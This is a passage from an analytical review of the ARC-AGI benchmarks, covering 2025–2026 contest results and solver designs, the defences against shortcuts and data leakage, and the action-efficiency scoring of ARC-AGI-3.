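The same design won again in 2025, on ARC-AGI-2. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, took a language model with four billion weights, small by current standards, and trained it on 3.26 million samples derived largely from synthetic puzzles. With test-time training on each task, it scored 24.03 per cent on the private set at about $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 per cent. In August, an earlier version of their system had scored 16.94 per cent on the public leaderboard. It wrote each grid from the first cell to the last and used 32 altered versions of each task to rank its answers. The ARChitects decided this approach would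 not be enough and switched to a model that revises the whole grid repeatedly.

Nguyen and Trinh later tested what kind of data improves NVARC's model. They wrote a generator with 12,000 rules, no two of which behaved the same on a fixed set of test cases, and used it to produce 95,993 tasks. Training on these tasks did not raise the average score, but training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised it from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent on the semi-private set. Better use of the hardware raised it to 33.06 per cent.

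The generated tasks had a far larger number of distinct rules, but they looked different from real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10 per cent of generated pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set. Familiarity with the kind of puzzle found in ARC seems to help a model more than variety does.

Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 2.6 points above NVARC's average, so the gain could be due to chance.

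### Small networks trained from scratch

NVARC's model was trained on ordinary text before it was trained on grids. Several researchers have shown that a network can do fairly well without that earlier training. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only seven million weights. It starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds, each using the question, the current answer and the model's internal state. ARC Prize reports that the model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

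Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got almost the same results with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after training for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the public training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. By September 2026, the best network in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) had reached 59.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary network without repeated rounds was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1, so the rounds can't explain most of the success there.

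These networks never learned facts from the internet, so their ARC-AGI-1 scores are hard to attribute to general knowledge. But they do learn from other ARC tasks, and Vakde says every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. CompressARC, which trains only on a single puzzle, reached just 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so shared concepts may account for much of the difference between its score and those of the other networks.

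Small networks have since improved on the harder test, ARC-AGI-2, too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the test's public leaderboard in 2026. That is higher than any contest entry of 2025.

### Longer reasoning and repeated revision

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps it can propose a rule, work through a demonstration, detect a mismatch and try something else, without a separate program to run the search.

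In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private test of ARC-AGI-1 at about $20 per task, and 87.5 per cent at an estimated $3,460 per task. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) cites these results from Chollet's report. The second run used more computing and cost 173 times as much for 11.8 more points, or about 1.6 points for every doubling of the cost.

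Chollet and colleagues report that o3 scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a score low enough to be noise. The model had done well on rules of one kind, but it did not do well on tasks in the same format whose rules were longer and interacted more.

Other developers built the loop of proposing and revising around an existing model. Jeremy Berman's post *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports 53.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The contest category allowed up to $10,000 in model fees for 500 tasks.

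Berman's later system evolves plain-English instructions for transforming the grid. A model writes many sets of instructions, and the system tries them on the demonstrations. It uses the mistakes to produce new sets, and repeats this until one gives the right output for every demonstration.

English can briefly express rules that a fixed language of primitives may lack. For example, FairlySymbolic had no primitive for "Recolour each object as the legend shows". But an English instruction is harder to check than a program. A computer runs a program the same way every time, whereas a model has to interpret the instruction and may carry it out wrongly, so a failed check doesn't prove that the instruction was wrong.

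In late 2025 the company Poetiq applied a loop of this kind to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the resulting system scored 54 per cent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 at $30.57 per task. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for longer reasoning, had scored 45 per cent at $77.16. The table also includes other systems from ARC Prize's analysis and one from 2026. All scores are from the semi-private set except NVARC's, which is from the private set.

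| System | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | $0.20 | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.81 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.20 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | $30.57 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | $77.16 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | $0.45 | 42.4% |

Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but multiplied the cost by 38. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released later, scored 11 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro at about half its cost. Poetiq's loop also improved with a better model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the loop scored 75 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, above the human average of 60 per cent, although ARC Prize had not yet run that version on the semi-private tasks.

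The dollar cost of a task is a poor measure of how many candidates a system had to consider, because systems set to reason for longer often do so even on easy tasks. On one ARC-AGI task, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) and Deep Think used 138,000, though both solved it.

### The contest of 2026

According to Nguyen and Trinh, an entry in the 2026 contest had to run without internet access on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors and finish 240 hidden tasks in 12 hours, an average of three minutes per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 per cent on the private set and announced that this would be the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

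Nguyen and Trinh calculated that Qwen3.8-27B, writing about 490 tokens per second on the contest hardware, could produce about 21 million tokens in 12 hours. That is about 62,000 tokens for each of roughly 340 test inputs, enough for one long attempt but not two. A reasoning model in this contest therefore could not write the thousands of programs per task that GPT-4o wrote in 2024.

Their first version of the system scored 26.81 per cent. They raised this to 44.03 per cent, mostly by changing how they used the model. They limited the length of its reasoning and started a first attempt at every test input before any second attempt. They also had the model write a Python program after each answer. If the program reproduced the demonstrations, its output could serve as the second official attempt. These outputs were highly reliable. Answers that the model gave because it had run out of tokens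 were rarely right.

Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67 per cent with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a tool for checking programs. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used the same model and type of hardware and scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard.

In Frieder's system, several agents work on a task independently. Each agent is a copy of the model that can write files, run code and react to the results over many steps. It writes and tests transformation programs in its own workspace, so one agent's early mistake does not mislead the others. A further stage, the refiner, then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate grids. It can compare programs that fit the demonstrations but produce different test outputs.

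Getting the model to run at all took much of the effort. The model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. Frieder removed some experts, stored the rest with only three bits per weight, and retrained the model to recover lost accuracy. A small additional model, trained on records of the agents at work, sped up their text generation. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to favour actions that led to success, used the same kind of record. One of the selected submissions used weights trained in this way.

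Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. The 30-point gap between the two systems supports the view that a model's name is a poor guide to what it can do in a contest, but it doesn't show how much each part of Frieder's system contributed.

Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent on the private set. The contest gives credit for each test input separately, so the score equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 per cent, with Tufa Labs in second place, and that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

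Commercial models outside the contest did even better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

The winning score rose from 24 to 91 per cent in one year, although entries still had to run on four L4 processors for at most 12 hours. Better models and better ways of using them can therefore explain the rise, but more computing during the test can't. However, the contest doesn't limit the computing used to train the models beforehand.

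### Is o3's success massive trialling?

Pfister and Jud deny that o3's score shows intelligence. They argue that every ARC-AGI task has the same structure, in which the solver picks operations from a small, finite set and combines them. Since a solver can test each combination on the demonstrations, it can keep trying poor ideas until one fits or it runs out of computing power. They call this massive trialling and think o3 works that way.

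Their main objection is that the method fails on most problems outside such puzzles, because a wrong attempt can do damage. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, for example, and a driver can't try a thousand ways round a bend. They also argue that finding a useful description of a problem is often harder than searching for a solution within one, and that ARC-AGI provides the description ready-made.

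Pfister and Jud are right that a solver can test ideas on an ARC-AGI task at no risk, which is rarely true of real-world decisions. Their account of how o3 got its score is weaker. They take the mechanism from Chollet's remark that the model has to explore an enormous number of paths through program space, not from a description by OpenAI. Chollet also called the result "a genuine breakthrough". o3 had already scored 75.7 per cent at $20 per task, so most of its success did not depend on the run that cost $3,460.

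They also write that a rule is correct exactly when it gives the right output for every example pair. But many of FairlySymbolic's longer programs fitted every example pair and still failed the test, so a solver also needs a way to choose the right rule among those that fit.

ARC Prize takes nearly the opposite view of such loops, writing that "from an information theory perspective, refinement is intelligence". On this view, a solver should be judged by how few candidates it needs to try, not by whether it tries them at all. A solver that finds the right program in thousands of tries, out of an astronomical number of possibilities, must have used information in the task about its rule, which is much of what people mean by understanding a puzzle.

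A language of 150 primitives has 2.6 × 10^17 eight-step chains, so picking out one of them takes about 58 bits. Suppose exactly one chain is correct and a guided search finds it within 8,000 tries. Trial and error then accounts for 13 bits, and the model's guidance has to supply the other 45.

The figures don't describe any real system. GPT-4o wrote Python, not chains of grid operations, and models that write grids directly search a different space. Many programs also have the same effect. If a million of the eight-step chains were correct, the guidance would provide only about 25 bits. That would still reduce the number of tries by a factor of about 30 million, so "massive trialling" poorly describes where the success came from.

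We can't tell from the number of bits how the model got its guidance. With a lookup table that contained the answer, the search would reach the right chain on the first try and score all 58 bits. Guidance that comes from training on nearly the same task is closer to memory than to understanding. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to know exactly what the model was trained on and test it on something else.

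### A test with new combinations

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, ran such an experiment. The training data covered 14 simple rules, such as mirroring a grid, moving everything one column to the right, or painting every coloured cell green, along with some combinations of two of these operations. The test used seven new rules made from the same operations. One moved everything to the right and painted it green. Another rotated the grid by 180 degrees, which is the same as mirroring it in both directions. Each test rule had ten examples, and each method got three minutes per example.

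Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. A small network, trained from scratch, uses the input, the target and all intermediate results so far to assign a probability to each possible next instruction. The system puts the partial programs in a queue, runs the most probable one, feeds the result back to the network and repeats until the output matches the target.

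Ouellette left out a brute-force comparison because the search space was too large for the time allowed. In GridCoder 2's language, just painting every coloured cell takes a program of 16 symbols, not counting separators, from a vocabulary of 45. There are about 3 × 10^26 strings of that length, though most are not valid programs.

GridCoder 2 solved 80 per cent of the test examples with search, but only 10 per cent when the same network had to follow its most probable choice at every step. The network's top choices therefore usually included at least one error, but it still ranked the right instructions high enough for a short search to find them. Without that ranking, the search would also have solved few examples.

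An earlier version, which did not show the network intermediate results, solved 43 per cent. That version also used a different language, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference. A program-evolving system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini solved 14 per cent, because it solved one of the seven rules every time and never solved the other six.

Test-time training did badly when Ouellette controlled what the model had been trained on. A language model trained from scratch on the same 14 rules, then adjusted on each test task, solved 10 per cent of the tasks. When the model started from weights trained on text, and rotated and mirrored exercises were allowed, it solved 90 per cent. Removing only the adjustment on each task lowered this to 50 per cent.

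Some of that success came from exercises that revealed the test rules. For example, "move everything to the left" was one of the new rules, but it is the same as a mirrored version of "move everything to the right". When Ouellette allowed such exercises but started from random weights, the score was 36 per cent, so the further rise to 90 must have come from what the model had learned from text. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, and found no substantial evidence that it teaches it new kinds of task.

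That conclusion fits the experiment, but the experiment used a small model, with half a billion weights, and only seven test rules. We can't infer from it what the much larger systems of 2026 can learn from a few demonstrations.

GridCoder 2 also found programs that Ouellette had not expected. One task required mirroring the grid and moving it one column to the right. The program from training also cleared the leftmost column, but GridCoder 2 left out that step because the column was already black. Ouellette presents this as a more efficient solution, which it is for that grid, but the shorter program would give a wrong answer on a grid with coloured cells in that column. The result shows that the system could adapt what it had learned to the case at hand, and also that nothing made it keep a step that the examples didn't require.

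In a final experiment, Ouellette added 11 primitives and 6 training rules and tested the system on real training tasks from ARC-AGI-2. Its language could express the rules of at most 18 of them. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of these, and the network without search solved 5. But the training set has 1,000 tasks, and the language could not express most of the others, largely because it had no way to pick out an object.

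## How static puzzles are designed to rule out shortcuts

The fourth premise is that the test's design rules out the remaining shortcuts. For the grid puzzles, the designers rely mainly on secret tasks, strict marking, limits on computing and trials with human volunteers.

### Secret tasks

Anyone can look up the answer to a published task, so Chollet and colleagues keep some of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks secret. They divide the benchmark into four sets:

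| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize and, during testing, the companies that run the models |
| Private evaluation | 120 | A few trusted people |

Entrants submit code that runs where the private set is stored, so the tasks never reach another computer that could save them. *Continual-ARC* (2026) explains this principle and copies the arrangement for its own benchmark.

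Commercial models run on their owners' computers, so ARC Prize has to send tasks out to test them, and it uses the semi-private set for this. Under its testing policy, companies must agree not to retain the data, and ARC Prize keeps web search off because a search could expose the tasks online. It acknowledges that some information may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year partly for that reason.

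Comparing scores on public and secret tasks can help detect overfitting, which means fitting a system too closely to known examples. On the first version, the public tasks were also easier, so a lower score on secret tasks doesn't prove overfitting. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, Claude 3.5 scores 21 per cent on public tasks and 14 per cent on semi-private ones, while Greenblatt's system scores 42 and 43 per cent.

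The designers of ARC-AGI-2 made its three evaluation sets equally hard for people, to within one percentage point. ARC Prize now accepts a new score from an outside team only if its public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Sets of 120 tasks are too small to support a limit that strict. If the sets were random samples, a system with a true success rate of 75 per cent would get scores more than three points apart about 60 per cent of the time by chance. Johan Land's solver, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, scored 76.1 per cent on the public set and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private one. According to the paper, the ban on retaining data lowered the second score.

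### Two attempts and exact marking

The limit of two attempts guards against guessing, but ARC Prize (2025) says in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2 that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need both attempts.

This defence works well against blind guessing but less well when a task has few plausible outputs. Beger and colleagues describe a ConceptARC task in which the answer seems to be a cyan line either at the top of the grid or on the right. A solver that doesn't know which applies will pass about half the time with one attempt, and every time with two, because it can submit both.

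Exact marking stops solvers from earning credit for answers that only resemble the correct one. Suppose a rule changes 12 cells of a 20-by-20 grid. A program that returns the input unchanged gets 97 per cent of the cells right. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a neural network that got 89.4 per cent of cells right on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks but only 0.34 per cent of whole grids.

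Exact marking can also count correct solutions as wrong. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in the wrong text format, such as rows with extra brackets, Claude Sonnet 4's score on ConceptARC rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent. o3's score in the same setting did not change. A low score can therefore result from poor formatting or one wrong cell, but it is hard to score highly without producing the right grids.

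### Limits on computing and internet access

Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't look anything up or call a more powerful model. ARC Prize estimated that each 2025 entry had about $50 worth of computing available.

The time limit restricts blind search but hardly affects a solver that needs to test only a few candidates. At a million programs a second, three minutes per task is enough time to test about a third of the four-step chains in a language of 150 primitives.

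For commercial models, ARC Prize caps the cost of a run at $10,000, or about $83 for each of 120 tasks. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $77.16 per task, just under the cap. A cap this high still allows extensive search, so ARC Prize also publishes the cost next to each score.

### Tasks chosen to resist search

ARC-AGI-2's designers excluded the tasks that entries had solved in 2020 and wrote new ones. Reviewers compared tasks in pairs and treated two tasks as redundant if they thought one program would probably solve both.

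Removing solved tasks protects only against methods like those of 2020. To make the new tasks harder for other methods, the designers studied where AI reasoning systems failed and concentrated on three kinds of difficulty.

- **Symbols with a meaning inside the task.** An object stands for something else, and the solver has to work out what from the grid itself.
- **Several interacting rules.** In task 898e7135, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits them into holes of the same shape. In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on those before it.
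- **Rules that depend on context.** In b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

Chollet and colleagues say that these tasks also contain more information than those in ARC-AGI-1, with larger grids and more objects. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one, whereas they could solve many of the earlier tasks almost immediately.

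### A task with its own legend

The public task e3721c99 shows why symbols are hard for a simple search program. Coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a legend. The solver has to colour each other shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. Favole and colleagues show that the second test grid is 30 by 30, so the solver has to get 900 cells right.

Here is a much smaller, made-up version, with 5 for grey:

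```
input                    output

2 2 2 . . 3 3 3 3 3      2 2 2 . . 3 3 3 3 3
2 . 2 . . 3 . 3 . 3      2 . 2 . . 3 . 3 . 3
2 2 2 . . 3 3 3 3 3      2 2 2 . . 3 3 3 3 3
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
5 5 5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5      3 3 3 3 3 . 2 2 2 2
5 . 5 . 5 . 5 . . 5      3 . 3 . 3 . 2 . . 2
5 5 5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5      3 3 3 3 3 . 2 2 2 2
```

The left grey shape has two holes, so it takes colour 3. The right one has a single wide hole, so it takes colour 2. Both contain two black cells, so a program that counts black cells instead of holes can't tell them apart.

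A chain of primitives could reproduce this pair in two steps: "paint grey objects with one hole colour 2" and "paint grey objects with two holes colour 3". But if the next grid has a legend with other colours, the chain fails. Adding steps doesn't help, because each step has a fixed colour and the right colour changes from grid to grid. The program has to read the colour from the legend:

```
for each grey object
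    count its holes
    find the coloured object with the same number of holes
    paint the grey object in that object's colour
```

This program is four lines long, but it needs a loop, a way to store a number, a comparison between two objects, and a colour that it looks up while it runs. A language whose primitives all turn one whole grid into another has none of these.

A programmer could add a primitive, "recolour by number of holes", that would solve the task in one step, but the next task might have a legend based on size or shape and need another primitive. A more general operation, "match objects by one property and copy another", would cover many such legends. Search in the simple languages of 2020 therefore fails on this design, but a richer language can still express the solution as a short program. According to ARC Prize, no leading AI reasoning system could solve this task when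 the benchmark came out in March 2025. By late 2026 the best systems solved more than 90 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so the three kinds of difficulty stopped trained models for less than two years.

### Testing the tasks on people

A puzzle that nobody can solve may be badly made. To rule this out, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people in San Diego, in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task they solved.

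Over 515 sessions, human participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 different test inputs, many of which the designers later dropped. They solved 62 per cent, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming experience and skill at puzzles had no clear relationship with performance, which supports the premise that the tasks don't need specialised knowledge.

A task qualified only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several test inputs, solving one of them was enough at this stage. ARC Prize's launch post lists the result as a human score of 100 per cent, next to an average of 60 per cent. The 100 per cent figure means that someone in the group solved each task, though no single participant solved them all.

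Published averages for human performance vary. For the final benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66 per cent of the test inputs they attempted, or 75 per cent when results are combined by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that easier training tasks raise these figures. It estimates about 53 per cent for the semi-private set because, on average, 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. If only eight people had tried each task, the estimate would be 60 per cent.

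The test conditions probably made people look less capable than they are. The researchers counted a task as attempted if a participant viewed it for more than five seconds. Participants also had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each success, so they had a reason to skip hard tasks.

The two-person rule is also lenient because a task that only one person in ten can solve has a 26 per cent chance of being solved by at least two people in a random group of ten. The LessWrong post makes this point and asks whether some tasks have several equally good answers. The post predicted that no system would ever score above 95 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 per cent, so few tasks can have more than two equally good answers, unless models have learned which answers the puzzle makers prefer.

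### What thousands of scores give away

Keeping the tasks secret protects them only partly, because contestants still see their scores. Four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them.

In principle, an entrant could use scores to leak the hidden tasks. A program that can solve 20 of them could withhold some answers to produce any score from 0 to 20, so each score could carry about 4.4 bits of information. A 10-by-10 grid takes 332 bits, so leaking one grid would take about 76 submissions.

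Gradual tuning, which the 2020 contest already allowed, is a more realistic danger. It can fit a program to those 100 tasks even if the entrant never learns what they are.

Luck adds to the problem. Scores from repeated runs of NVARC, the winning system of 2025, had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If a team submitted the same system 50 times, its best score would be about four points above its average.

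For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers therefore show contestants their semi-private scores during the contest and use the private set only for the final ranking, so a lucky semi-private score gives no advantage in that ranking. But the semi-private set is now exposed in the same way the old private set was. The 2025 contest alone had 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues, and ARC Prize also uses the semi-private set to test commercial models.

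### Colour codes that nobody mentioned

A model can also gain an advantage from public material without seeing any secret task. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6. These are the standard ARC colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only arrays of digits and never mentioned ARC or colours.

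The model is unlikely to have matched both digits to their colours by chance. Even someone who knew the ten colours would guess both correctly only 1 time in 90. The model must have learned the code in training, and it identified the kind of puzzle from the format alone.

This doesn't show that the model had seen any secret tasks, because the colour code appears in public software and papers. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues take the evidence to support their more limited claim that training on similar public tasks can raise scores on secret ones, but they say they can't measure by how much.

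Beger and colleagues tried a simple test of how much models depend on the usual format. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and gave the public tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The rules stayed the same. Each score below is the average of two runs:

| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

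They conclude that the model has overfitted to the digits. That may be right, but language models are trained on many arrays of numbers outside ARC and few arrays of punctuation marks, so they might handle symbols worse even without any ARC training. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for magenta and 6 for green, would better test whether the model relies on the usual colour code. The model kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score, so most of its success didn't depend on the usual format.

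Calibration may have made the problem worse. ARC-AGI-2's designers made its public and secret sets alike so that scores would be comparable, but this similarity also means a model can gain more from training on the public tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* took the opposite approach, publishing only a small share of its games and deliberately leaving some of the secret games' mechanics out of the public ones.

### Many puzzles about one idea

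Despite these defences, a system can still reach the right grid by the wrong rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* addresses this by testing each concept in many forms, since a shortcut that works for one form is unlikely to work for all of them. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task. For sameness, one task is to keep only objects with the same shape, another is to keep lines that point the same way, and a third is to compare the two halves of a grid.

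The designers compared 415 people with Wind's program and OpenAI's GPT-4, allowing three attempts at each test input. On average over the 16 concepts, people scored 91 per cent, Wind's program 51 per cent and GPT-4 19 per cent. The program's results varied widely by concept. It scored 77 per cent on extending lines to a boundary but only 23 per cent on copying, while people scored over 90 per cent on both. Its successes on a few copying tasks were therefore poor evidence that it could copy objects in general.

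This method works only if developers don't tailor their systems to the concepts. The tasks have been public since 2023, and Favole and colleagues' solver passed nearly all of them once it had operations designed for these tasks. The benchmark's designers also admit that a few tasks are ambiguous or have shortcuts, such as copying the test input.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

The rules that Beger and colleagues collected from models and people give more direct evidence of such shortcuts. The models' rules cover all 480 ConceptARC test inputs, and the human rules come from the 2023 study. The researchers, who include ConceptARC's co-creator Melanie Mitchell, sorted the rules by hand into those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that didn't fit. When four researchers independently sorted a sample, pairs agreed 85 per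 cent of the time.

The table covers only correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

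In one task, each input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. For a made-up row 1, 3, 7, this correctly gives 3, but it also gives 3 for the row 3, 7, 1, where the middle colour is 7. Claude's rule still fitted every demonstration and happened to give the correct test grid.

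Another task asks which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide part of the lowest one. This shortcut also worked on the task's other test inputs, so a perfect score would not have revealed it.

The comparison with people depends heavily on how the unclear or missing human rules in the last column are counted. If all of them were shortcuts, people used unintended or wrong rules for about 26 per cent of their correct grids, almost as often as o3. Leaving them out gives 9 per cent. The true difference is probably large, but the study can't establish its size.

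A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The researchers checked for this and found that rule and grid matched in more than 90 per cent of cases. The rules are therefore useful evidence, although a model could still find an answer one way and explain it another. Each model also attempted a sample of 48 test inputs three times, and its rules fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases. The same model may therefore find the intended idea on one run and a shortcut on the next.

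### Newer models and more demanding tests

The models in that study date from 2025, but newer ones also do worse when a test requires more than one correct grid. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five tests to each task: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right grid 89.1 per cent of the time but passed all five extra tests on only 58.2 per cent of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 87.6 and 37.6 per cent. Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since one that passes each of five independent tests 80 per cent of the time passes all five only 33 per cent of the time. Both models passed all five more often than their results on the separate tests would predict if the tests were independent.

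Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new tasks about the same 16 concepts, each with ten test inputs. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, got 63.5 per cent of the test inputs right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks.

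If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely on each task, those two figures would be the same. The gap could mean that models often use rules that work only for some inputs. But a model that always found the right rule and had a one-in-ten chance of a slip on each grid would also get all ten right on only 35 per cent of tasks. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the wrong grids follow a different rule or contain isolated mistakes.

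## Interactive puzzles that count every action

A solver working on a grid puzzle can test millions of programs on the demonstrations before it uses either of its two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't allow this unscored practice. The solver has to discover the rules by playing, and every move counts against its score.

### A game with no stated rules or goal

Each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. After each move, the player sees the new grid or a short animation. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on any of the 4,096 cells.

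ARC Prize tells the player which actions are available, but not what they do, which object the player controls or how to win. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the prior knowledge a game may rely on now includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

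In the public game ls20, the player carries a symbol to a goal, where it must match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. In level 5, the rotation marker moves around, so the player has to time the contact. New players have to work all this out for themselves. In the tests described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of the thirteen people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

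### Why blind play fails

With five possible moves at each step, there are 5^20 sequences of twenty moves, or about 10^14. The designers built their game engine to run at 1,000 frames a second. At that speed, playing every sequence would take about 60,000 years.

Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so a search can merge them, as program searches merge equivalent programs. On an open board, a piece that moves one cell at a time in four directions can reach at most 841 cells in twenty moves. But the player has to move the piece to each cell in turn, which takes at least 840 moves to cover them all. If a person needs 20 moves to finish the level, a player who needs 840 gets 0.06 per cent of the credit.

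Players can't avoid the action count by restarting. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a reset returns the player to the start of the current level and itself counts as an action.

The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they win no more than once in 10,000 tries on any level after the introductory ones. They tolerated lucky wins on introductory levels, and a random player beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

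### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level, it compares the agent's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives these rules for a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

```
level score S = the smaller of
    1.15
    (h / a)²

game score = the smaller of
    (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
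    (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + ... + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

An uncompleted level scores zero. The total score is the average over all games. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly, because it caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32.

If the human baseline for a level is 20 moves and an agent takes 60, the agent scores (20/60)², or 11 per cent, on that level. An agent that wins a whole game but takes three times the human number of moves on every level also scores 11 per cent. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game but never completes the fifth scores 10/21, or 48 per cent.

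Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted moves heavily, and the weights make later levels count for more. The cap lets a very efficient level make up for a slightly inefficient one, but not for a level the agent failed to complete.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run when an agent has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4 per cent. This overlooks the points the agent could earn on later levels. Suppose an agent needs six times the baseline to learn the controls on level 1 and then matches people on the other five levels. The cut-off would reduce its score from 95 per cent to zero, because the run would end before it completed level 1.

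### Who sets the human baseline

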